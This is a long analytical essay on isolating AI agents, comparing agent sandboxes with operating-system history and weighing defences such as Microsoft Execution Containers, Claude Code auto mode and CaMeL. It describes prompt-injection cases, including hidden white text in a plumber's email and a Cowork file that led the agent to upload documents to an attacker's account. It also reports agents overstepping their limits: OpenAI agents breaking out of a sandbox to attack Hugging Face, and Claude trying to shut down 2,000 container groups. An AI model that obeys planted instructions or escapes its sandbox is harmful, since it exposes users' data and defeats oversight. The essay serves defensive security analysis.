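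The virtual machine did not prevent every leak. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed traffic to them. Someone outside the company showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter checked where the documents were going but not whose account would receive them. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers unless they carry the credentials of that Cowork session.

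Strong isolation also made Cowork harder for companies to supervise, because their security software can monitor ordinary programs on a PC but not activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of that activity, but concedes that this is not the same as monitoring it live.

### Why Codex needed its own sandbox on Windows

When the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything they could do themselves. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why none of three existing Windows tools solved the problem.

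App containers suit a program whose developer knows in advance what it will need. Codex runs whatever tools a programming job requires, including Git, Python and many others written for a user with ordinary rights. Old software was therefore an obstacle again, even though Codex was new.

Windows Sandbox, a temporary virtual machine, could run almost any program. But it opens a separate, empty desktop, and Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's own tools. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

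The third candidate was the integrity levels that came with Windows Vista. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the project folder as low too, so that Codex could write there and almost nowhere else. But every other low-integrity process on the computer could then have written to the project too, including a browser process that an attacker had taken over.

Wiesen's first working version created an extra identity in Windows, called sandbox-write, that belonged to no real person. Before Codex could change a file, Windows checked that both the user and this identity had permission. If a command tried to change the user's tax return, Windows blocked it because sandbox-write didn't have permission, even though the user did. Codex could change files in the project folder because both had permission there.

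This worked for files but not for the network. The Windows firewall can apply a rule to a user or a program, but it couldn't apply one to the extra identity. Blocking Python would have blocked it for the user too. The first version instead changed settings that many programs check before they connect, so that their connections failed. A program that ignored those settings could still connect.

OpenAI solved this by creating two extra Windows accounts, one with network access and one that the firewall cuts off. Codex runs commands under one of them, with the same double check on writing. Android separates its apps in much the same way, but on Windows an administrator has to approve the new accounts. The setup program also has to give them permission to read many folders, because Windows normally stops one user from reading another's files.

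### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft previewed a more general answer, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says Windows should provide containment, so that it no longer depends only on the app or the model. A developer writes a policy, which the agent can't change, listing the files and network addresses a task needs. MXC then runs the task in a suitable container.

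Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's settings. It might try to change those settings to finish faster, which could break the site. With a suitable policy, Windows lets the agent read the settings but not change them.

MXC offers isolation of several strengths, ranging from separate processes and user sessions to small virtual machines and Linux containers, which Microsoft was still planning in June (InfoQ, *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents*, 2026). A developer can isolate a single tool, the runtime or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session while its commands run in containers, much as Codex's commands do.

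The protection depends on the policy. If a developer lists the user's whole documents folder because that is easier than working out which files the agent needs, MXC will let the agent access all of it. The protection also depends on the software that turns policies into limits. During the preview, Microsoft warned that some of the limits this software generated were too loose, and promised to correct them before wider release.

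MXC has been generally available since October 2026, but users can't switch it on for every agent. Like app containers for desktop programs, it is optional for developers, so an agent whose developer does nothing still runs with the user's full rights. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that companies will "soon" be able to manage MXC containers centrally, for agents whose developers have already built MXC in.

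## Whether AI agents will repeat the delay

Protection for agents is so uneven that some agent developers think computing is back in the 1980s. Others point out that several makers shipped a sandbox within months of their first release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about language models, predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026) both that the industry would solve sandboxing within a year and that coding agents would suffer a security disaster.

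### Back to MS-DOS

Vonng's *Agent OS* compares coding agents to DOS programs, whose safety depended on their programmers' care. Agents act directly on the user's files, and Vonng argues that their makers rely on trust where an operating system would rely on isolation. Temporal's *From MS-DOS to the agentic OS* reports a similar comparison by the company's chief executive, Samar Abbas. Temporal sells infrastructure for agents and Vonng works on database software for them, so both gain if readers decide that agents need a new layer of software beneath them. Vonng doesn't expect another thirty-year wait. *Agent OS* describes the industry as moving through that history quickly, and its main predictions cover two or three years.

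Li and colleagues suggest a reason why developers would repeat a well-known mistake. Operating-system designers assumed that any program might be hostile and added each protection against a particular threat, whereas agent makers treated the model as a cooperative component. A developer who thinks this way adds a shell tool, checks that the agent can run the right command, and sees no need to block the wrong ones. Agents gained most of an operating system's functions in about three years, but the protections came late and often only as written advice to the model.

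That explanation fits the protections inside an agent better than those outside it. All five agents that Li and colleagues surveyed had some form of sandbox on the host computer, and most of the missing protections were internal.

Agent makers are also competing to ship, and Anderson's theory predicts that they will leave protection out under those conditions. Claude Code launched with an approval prompt, which Anthropic calls "the simplest possible defense". In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) count dozens of competing frameworks, with no agreement on what a platform should guarantee. They note that operating systems and cloud platforms each took about a decade to standardise, and they expect agents to take considerable time too.

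Isolation doesn't have to wait for a standard. Unix had isolated processes by the mid-1970s, more than a decade before POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, appeared in 1988. Makers can start without a standard, though each has to spend money building its own sandbox.

Habit may be harder to overcome. Willison (2025) endorses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. Vaughan used the term for organisations that break a safety rule, get away with it, and come to treat the breach as normal. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rehberger argues that companies are doing this with agents because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

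Some invented numbers show how this could happen without anyone being foolish. Suppose one unsandboxed session in 10,000 ends in a serious loss, and a developer runs five sessions on each of 250 working days:

chance of a year without a loss = 0.9999^1,250 = 88%

Most developers would conclude from their own experience that the risk was negligible. A million such developers would together have 125,000 serious losses a year.

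### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

Makers of agents can sandbox them with tools already in current operating systems, so they don't have to wait for new hardware or a new kernel. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, using macOS's built-in Seatbelt and the Linux kernel's namespaces. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the same approach on the Mac in Cursor, another editor with a built-in agent.

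Windows is the main exception. Wiesen concluded that no single Windows tool met a coding agent's needs, so OpenAI had to combine several. Zed and Cursor avoid the problem by running their Windows sandboxes inside WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux on a Windows PC. Zed doesn't sandbox commands that run in an ordinary Windows shell.

Vendors can also change millions of installations quickly. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new default for how Claude Code approves actions, and new sessions began using it a week later. In the 1990s, a family had to buy a new version of Windows or a new computer to get a safer default.

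Some agents don't run on the user's computer. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, which Willison described at its launch in May 2025, did its work in a sandbox with no network connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reports that the web version of Claude Code also runs in isolated cloud environments. These vendors have the same reason to isolate programs as the computer centres of the 1960s, because they run strangers' code on shared machines. They also bear much of the loss if one customer's agent damages another's work.

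The best argument for a short delay is that a sandbox makes an agent more pleasant to use. A cautious runtime without one has to ask the user about nearly every command, while a sandboxed agent can work freely inside the project folder and ask only when a command needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's new sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones.

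A developer who answers 50 approval prompts a day, at ten seconds each, spends about eight minutes on them. Cutting the prompts by 84 percent leaves eight, which take 80 seconds. The cut saves more time when the user is away, because an agent that stops for approval just after its user leaves for lunch does nothing more until the user returns. Buyers can see this benefit, whereas they couldn't see memory protection in a shop.

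Both percentages come from companies describing their own products, and they measure different things, so they don't show which sandbox works better.

### Months from release to sandbox

| Agent | First release | Sandbox available | Months | On by default | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud version | May 2025 | May 2025 | 0 | May 2025 | 0 |
| Codex on the Mac | April 2025 | April 2025 | 0 | By April 2026 | At most 12 |
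| Codex on Windows | April 2025 | Between September 2025 and April 2026 | 5–12 | By April 2026 | 5–12 |
| Cursor on the Mac | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 | October 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Code on Mac and Linux | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | Not by October 2026 | More than 20 |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 | January 2026 | 0 |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Optional | Within a year | Not by late 2026 | More than 12 |

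Some of these dates are approximate. When OpenAI released Codex for the terminal, Willison (2025) noted that its standing instructions already described a sandbox. According to an early README file, Codex would use one in "full-auto" mode, in which the agent acts without asking. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the sandbox was on for all three operating systems unless users opted out, but this may have become the default well before then. The Windows row may overstate the wait because it measures from Codex's first release on any system.

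Every agent in the table had a sandbox available within about a year. Home PCs got process isolation sixteen years after the 386, and the Mac App Store took five years to require Apple's sandbox. In this respect agents look more like the iPhone than like DOS, as the earlier cases would predict for a new product with little existing software.

The last column is less encouraging. A year after its release, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default, and according to Anthropic it doesn't work on Windows outside WSL. Availability made little difference to home users of Windows NT, and the same may be true now of a setting that most people never change. Also, the products in the table are well known and mostly come from companies with security teams, so smaller makers may be slower.

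### What it costs to isolate an agent

A command sandbox adds little overhead because the command remains an ordinary process, with extra rules about what it can reach. A virtual machine needs its own kernel and memory, and it has to start up before the agent can use it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists both for Claude Code users, along with several options in between.

Starting a virtual machine for every command would be wasteful, since many commands finish in under a second. Agent makers can instead start one for a whole session. If the virtual machine takes ten seconds to start and the agent then works for an hour, the delay is about 0.3 percent of the job.

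Memory is a more serious expense than it was two years ago. TechSpot cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices have risen more than 400 percent since the start of 2024, largely because of demand from AI. Suppose a gigabyte cost $3 then and costs five times as much now, and each virtual machine needs 4 GB:

4 × $15 = $60 for one agent, and 10 × $60 = $600 for ten agents

One virtual machine would use about $60 of memory, or 6 percent of the price of a $1,000 laptop. That is less than the 10 to 19 percent that Windows NT's extra memory added to the price of a computer in 1995, and the laptop may already have the 4 GB to spare. Ten virtual machines, one for each agent, would be too expensive for most people. Running all ten agents in one virtual machine would bring the cost back to about $60, but the agents would no longer be protected from one another.

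Hardware cost is a poor reason to run a single agent without protection, but it could discourage strong isolation between many agents on a cheap laptop. This cost may matter more in future, because the chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year yet for shortages. Cloud vendors pay high memory prices too, but they can share each server's memory among customers whose agents aren't all busy at once.

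### Add-ons that expect full access

Old software was the best explanation for the earlier delays, and agents are beginning to accumulate their own. Claude Code's sandbox covers only the shell commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic, local tool servers and hooks (commands that a user or project sets to run automatically at certain points) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A developer who writes a tool server today doesn't have to check whether it would work inside a sandbox, just as Windows XP developers didn't have to test their programs under a standard account.

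Claude Code also lets commands run outside its sandbox to avoid breaking people's work. Users can exempt tools such as Docker, which don't work inside the sandbox. If a command fails there, the agent can ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can disable these exceptions, but a less attentive user may believe the sandbox is on when it isn't.

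One development team's settings show how such exceptions arise. *Claude Code Sandbox* (Hartherz, 2026) explains that the team's tests needed Unix sockets, channels that programs on the same computer use to communicate. The Linux sandbox couldn't allow some sockets and block others, so the team allowed them all. Otherwise, Hartherz writes, Claude Code couldn't run the tests or would have to leave the sandbox more often. This was probably sensible, but it gave sandboxed commands a way to reach other programs on the computer.

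Anthropic made a larger concession when it moved Claude Cowork's loop and local tool servers out of the virtual machine. It moved the loop for reliability, but the tool servers also had compatibility problems. Anthropic says updates to the virtual machine could break software the servers depended on, and the servers were harder to audit inside it.

People who expect a long delay can reasonably compare this with Windows NT 4.0, in which Microsoft moved graphics code into the kernel for speed. In both cases, a company gave up some of its strong isolation to make the product work better but did not remove it entirely.

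The tool servers are more worrying than the loop. Anthropic wrote the loop and could move it back in a later version of Cowork, but it can't rewrite the thousands of tool servers that other people have built. Each new server that assumes full access makes a stricter default more disruptive.

### Approval fatigue

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the prompts in Windows Vista, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users do think about some questions, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work.

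Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain by these conditions, and it suggests that adding prompts would make each one less useful.

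Auto mode is Anthropic's answer. A second model reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It missed 116, and the testers had refused only six of those. Asking the tester as well would have raised the total from 89.0 to 89.6 percent:

(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. The sandbox, which also reduces permission prompts, remains optional. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the preference for auto mode by calling sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens it.

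Auto mode undermines the argument that convenience will sell sandboxes, because users want fewer interruptions and a vendor can now provide that without enforcing a boundary. It is less dependable than an enforced boundary. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17 percent. Willison points out that even the 89 percent result leaves 11 percent of harmful actions unblocked.

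Auto mode catches things that an ordinary sandbox can't. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers in a data centre, which would have stopped other people's training jobs. The agent had legitimate access to those systems, so a limit on local files would not have helped. A careful maker would use both safeguards, but for now Anthropic has turned on auto mode, the one less likely to break anything.

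### How many people work without a sandbox

Anthropic's usage figures give only a partial answer:

| Measure, Claude Code in mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that start with approval checks switched off | 25% |
| Users who have ever switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active terminal users who have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |

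None of these figures measures unsandboxed use. Someone who switches off the checks may be working inside a virtual machine, where that is fairly safe. The sandbox is off by default, so even people who leave the checks on have no sandbox unless they enable it. The share of sessions without one is therefore probably well above 25 percent.

Many of the rules in the last row allow any Python program to run, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job.

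### Still waiting for the disaster

In the worst version of the disaster Willison forecast, a worm would use prompt injection to take over a developer's agent, then add itself to the software packages the developer publishes. It would spread when other people's agents downloaded those packages. Willison admits to having predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months without one happening.

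Rehberger thinks organisations become careless in quiet periods, but a sceptic could take that record as evidence that the danger is smaller than security researchers think, partly because models have become much harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, though the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, each run ten times. Against Codex, which has its own automatic reviewer, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded, although OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

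Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes an incident that made news in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gives laboratories a strong reason to build better sandboxes, but it gives ordinary users less reason to turn one on, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and didn't target anyone's laptop. Code Red and Blaster similarly led Microsoft to fix network services in Windows long before it limited what programs could do with a user's files.

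### Where the two forecasts part

Much of the disagreement arises because people use one word for two protections. Most of the products above added a sandbox around the agent's commands within about a year, so the MS-DOS comparison is already out of date for them. Separation inside the agent, between tools, sub-agents and sources of text, has barely begun. People can therefore fairly predict either a short delay or a long one, depending on which protection they mean.

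The sides disagree more deeply about whether a model's judgement can replace a boundary. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent when they could adapt and try 100 times. The first figure may be acceptable to a user who works mainly with their own files. The second is more relevant to an agent that browses the web, because an attacker who can place text on thousands of web pages gets many attempts. If those rates keep falling, makers will have less reason to put up with the inconvenience of sandboxes.

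Anthropic could probably turn on Claude Code's command sandbox by default for Mac and Linux users now and deal with the complaints, since Codex and Cursor already run that way. Requiring every tool server to work inside a boundary would break far more add-ons, and the change will get harder each year that developers can ignore the problem.

Coding agents will probably run commands in a sandbox by default within a year or two, with Windows last. Personal agents such as OpenClaw may take longer, because people install them to use their email, calendar and files together, and a tight sandbox would block much of that. Least privilege inside the agent could easily take many years, as it has on desktop computers.

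## Where the comparison with operating systems breaks down

Even if agent makers finish all of this work, and every command, tool and sub-agent has only the rights its task needs, an attacker could still talk the agent into misusing those rights. Process isolation controls what a program can reach, but it can't help a language model tell which of the sentences it reads are instructions to follow.

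### Instructions that arrive as data

Ordinary computers have a version of this problem. The Blaster worm could get a processor to run part of an incoming message as code because programs and data share the same memory. Processors can now mark a region of memory as data only and raise a fault if a program tries to run instructions stored there.

Pirch and colleagues compare data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running memory marked as data, with defences against prompt injection. They find prompt injection harder to prevent, because instructions and data are both ordinary language and current models can't reliably separate them. Even a warning such as "untrusted web page" is just more text to the model.

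### The plumber's email

A family asks its assistant to reply to a plumber's email and accept whichever offered time suits them. Someone has broken into the plumber's account and added a line to the email, hidden in white text, asking for a list of the days this month when nobody will be home. The assistant follows both the family's request and the intruder's.

| Action | Why the runtime allows it |
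|---|---|
| Read the plumber's email | The family asked for a reply to it |
| Read the calendar | The assistant needs it to choose a time |
| Send a message to the plumber | The family asked for this too |

A stranger now knows when the house will be empty. A sandbox that checked each action separately would have allowed all three actions, because the assistant used only permitted files and addresses.

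*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the Chinese technology company Tencent, argues that sandboxing alone can't stop an attacker from combining permitted actions like this. It points out that people authorise a task, whereas operating systems grant general access to files and networks. Its design would require an agent to declare in advance what a task needs and which information may go where.

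Such a declaration is hard to write even in the plumber example. A rule against sending calendar information to outsiders would stop the leak, but it would also block the legitimate reply, because accepting Tuesday reveals that someone will be home that day. A rule that allowed sharing only one appointment time would work, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

### The confused deputy

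In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone has tricked into misusing its legitimate rights. The classic example is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler records what each user owes, so it is allowed to write to the billing file, but users are not. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The operating system allows this because the compiler has the right to write there, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

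Memory protection doesn't help, because the compiler never touches another program's memory. One remedy is to make the user supply a capability with the request. A capability is a token that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The user has no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The Mac's file dialog works similarly. When the user chooses a letter, a sandboxed word processor gets access to that letter.

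Li and colleagues call prompt injection a confused deputy "in the original sense" and conclude that decades of operating-system defences can help against it. That is reasonable, but those defences depend on identifying who made a request. In the original confused deputy example, a compiler receives a file name from a known user, whereas when a model requests access to a family's calendar, the request doesn't reliably show whether the family or an email the model read prompted it.

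Taking rights away from the assistant makes it less useful. A phone can keep a game out of a banking app's files because the game doesn't need them, but an assistant is useful because it carries information between mail, files and the web. If a maker gave each of these its own agent, the agents would still have to exchange information to answer the plumber.

### A leak through an approved service

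The Claude Cowork leak described earlier, in which documents went to an attacker's account on an approved service, was a real case of this. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Superalign credits the discovery to researchers at the security company PromptArmor and reports that the attack worked on several Claude models without the user's explicit approval.

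Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function of the service at that address. If a service offers both search and file storage, approving it for search also allows uploads.

Anthropic's repair, which checks whose session a request belongs to, resembles a capability. The company put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The check blocks this route, but it doesn't stop the model from following hidden instructions in the next file.

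### Five problems without a ready-made defence

Li and colleagues also list five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over directly, because the usual defence relies on something agents lack. They don't include prompt injection because they count it as an old attack under a new name.

| Problem | What an operating system provides | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A log written by the kernel, out of the program's reach | Write their own logs, in files their tools can change |
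| Resuming a session | Saved state that others can't easily forge | Load a forged record as though the user had typed it |
| Time | A clock that ordinary programs can't set | Accept the time that a tool reports |
| Errors | Codes with fixed meanings | Read error messages as ordinary text, which can influence their next action |
| Usage limits | Caps on memory and processor time | Spend money on every piece of text the model handles, which those caps don't cover |

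Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all loaded the forged record in the researchers' tests. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the models could check the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

Most of these problems look like unfinished engineering. A developer could keep the log where the agent can't write, sign saved sessions, get the time directly from the operating system and set a spending limit. Error messages are harder, because an agent has to read them to fix a fault and an attacker may have written them. Since that is another case of prompt injection and the other problems look fixable, the list is weaker evidence against the comparison than the plumber's email.

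### Planning before reading

People who think the comparison can be rescued point to designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. A well-known one is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, describes its parts. They would handle the plumber roughly like this:

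1. A planning model reads the family's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the times on offer, compares them with the calendar and sends back one that is free.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs to know what the email says, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer where the planning model can't see it.
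4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

The hidden line reaches only the second model, so it can't add a search for days when the house is empty. This design is much closer to process isolation than a single message list, because the two models work on separate text and exchange information through a channel the interpreter controls.

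The hidden line can still make the second model give a false answer, such as a time the plumber never offered. The program can limit the harm by accepting only a date and an hour. The labels are meant to catch private information before it reaches the wrong person, but the policy again needs an exception for the appointment.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents in which a coordinator hands work to specialists in areas such as email or web pages. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases containing planted instructions with each of five models. They first protected each agent separately, then tried their own extension, multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

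| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL on each agent | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

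The task figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 tasks it refused, perhaps because the test looked like an attack. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, the coordinator copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, and that agent's planner treated the text as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

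CaMeL looks better for current models in the averages than in the separate rows. GPT-4.1 became much more secure under multi-CaMeL but completed less than a third as many tasks. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points of usefulness, although no attack had worked on it without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate may reflect the attacks in this test, and that stronger ones might succeed.

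Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the plumber's email says that bookings have moved to a web page, an ordinary agent can open the page, but a CaMeL agent can open it only if its planner allowed for that.

Models that plan better should therefore lose less performance, and a second test partly supports this. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 points. GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, which could be due to chance, but Fable 5, also a strong model, lost 21.4.

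Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because almost anything may appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out responses to many possible screens in advance. Its plans contained about 40 branches, compared with four in a test where agents used ordinary tools. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, leading the agent to follow a branch of its own plan to a hostile site.

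Both studies left out CaMeL's policies on where information may go, so they measured only the protection of the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) turned the policies on and found that CaMeL blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. They report near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for their own design, which suggests that security doesn't have to reduce usefulness, although nobody else has yet shown the same result in everyday products. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its planner has to write a whole program.

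No design of this type may be able to stop some attacks. One of the test tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. If an attacker has edited the file, the user has in effect told the agent to obey the attacker. Garby and colleagues note that four independently built systems fail on mostly the same few cases, including one where a document tells the agent to make a payment. Labels can show that an instruction came from the document, but not whether the user would have agreed to it.

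### Models that resist injection

The alternative is to train models to ignore planted instructions, which costs the user much less convenience. Anthropic's models have improved quickly at this:

| Model | Date of figures | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding in a restricted setting | 0% in 200 attempts |
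| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Gray Swan, general | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan, general | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Browsing the web | None in 129 scenarios |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The other figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Opus 5. Anthropic has since released newer models.

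Only the two general Gray Swan rows, for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, compare different models on the same test. The Opus 4.6 rows show how much the setting matters. The model resisted every attack in a narrow coding job, but when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying, the attacker succeeded more often than not. Comparing companies is harder because the main laboratories publish different kinds of figures, as VentureBeat found in mid-2026.

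The browser result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the risk is zero. If they were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

Real attackers look for whatever the test left out. Even a very low attack success rate matters when many agents read the same text. If 100,000 assistants read a page with a hidden instruction and 0.1 percent obey it, 100 people lose data.

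OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Superalign attributes a similar view to the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. The later Opus 5 results make both views look somewhat more pessimistic, but don't refute them, because both are about a complete fix. Anthropic likewise says that protection inside the model will never be 100 percent effective, though it has commercial reasons to present its models as safe.

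### Limiting the damage and recognising the user

The lesson from operating systems about limiting damage still applies. If the family's assistant doesn't have permission to read tax returns, the hidden line in the plumber's email can't get it to reveal them, however the model interprets that line. Better models are fooled less often, but the limits still matter when they are.

The same history helps much less in deciding whose instructions an agent should follow. When a user starts a program on Unix or Windows, the kernel records whose it is and associates that identity with every later request the program makes. In most agents, the user's request and an attacker's can appear in the same message list, and the model acts on either with the same rights.

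CaMeL restores some of the distinction by letting only the user's words shape the plan. That suits jobs the user can describe in advance. But people also want to hand an assistant a full inbox and have it work out what needs doing, which means the messages have to influence the plan. For that kind of work, which requests the assistant follows still depends largely on the model's judgement.

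## Which pressures could bring isolation to agents sooner

Nobody can yet make a model reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, but agent makers can already limit what an agent can access. In the 1990s, home users had to wait until Microsoft decided isolation was worth the trouble. Agent makers may adopt it sooner, because platform owners, large customers, courts, lawmakers and bad publicity can all put pressure on them to turn sandboxing on.

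### Platform owners

Suppose an agent has a million users, and sandboxing all its tool servers would break enough add-ons to drive away 30,000 users. If a phone's only app store refuses unsandboxed agents, the maker will accept the sandbox rather than lose all million users. On a Windows PC, a store's refusal would lose the maker very few users, because people can download the agent from its website. The Mac fits this reasoning, since nearly all apps in Apple's store are sandboxed, while sandboxing is much rarer outside it.

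An operating system can also confine a program regardless of where it came from, as Android does. To confine only agents, Windows would have to distinguish them from other programs, which is hard because an agent's runtime opens files and network connections much as a backup program does. Microsoft could instead confine every new program, but this would break a lot of desktop software. Microsoft Execution Containers are therefore optional for developers. More developers might adopt them if Microsoft reserved benefits, such as a place in its store or access to new Windows features, for agents that use them.

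Competition law limits how tightly Apple, Google and Microsoft can confine other companies' agents, because all three make agents too. If Apple confined rivals' agents while its own assistant could read the user's mail and files, they would have good reason to complain. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open many system features to competitors. The platforms can restrict that access to protect the system, but only when strictly necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should share the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses.

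After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft said that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission obliged it to give other security companies the same access to Windows as its own products had. A sandbox that also confines the platform owner's agent should be easier to defend to regulators, but the owner then has to give up an advantage over its competitors.

### Large buyers

A family can't persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to change a default, but a large company might. Suppose a company pays $50 a month for each of 10,000 employees to use a coding agent, and refuses to renew unless the agent has a proper sandbox on Windows. If building one takes ten engineers a year, at $400,000 each:

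10,000 × $50 × 12 = $6 million a year in sales, against 10 × $400,000 = $4 million to build it

One determined customer can therefore justify the work, and the maker can then give the sandbox to everyone else at little extra cost.

The American government used its purchasing power to push for more secure computers in the 1980s. A 1987 policy required many shared federal computers to reach a security level called C2 by 1992. A C2 system had to protect its kernel from other programs, control each user's access to files and keep a log. Microsoft designed Windows NT with C2 in mind and obtained the rating for NT 3.5 in 1995. But the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection, and most offices ran NT on networked computers, so it was little evidence of security in daily use.

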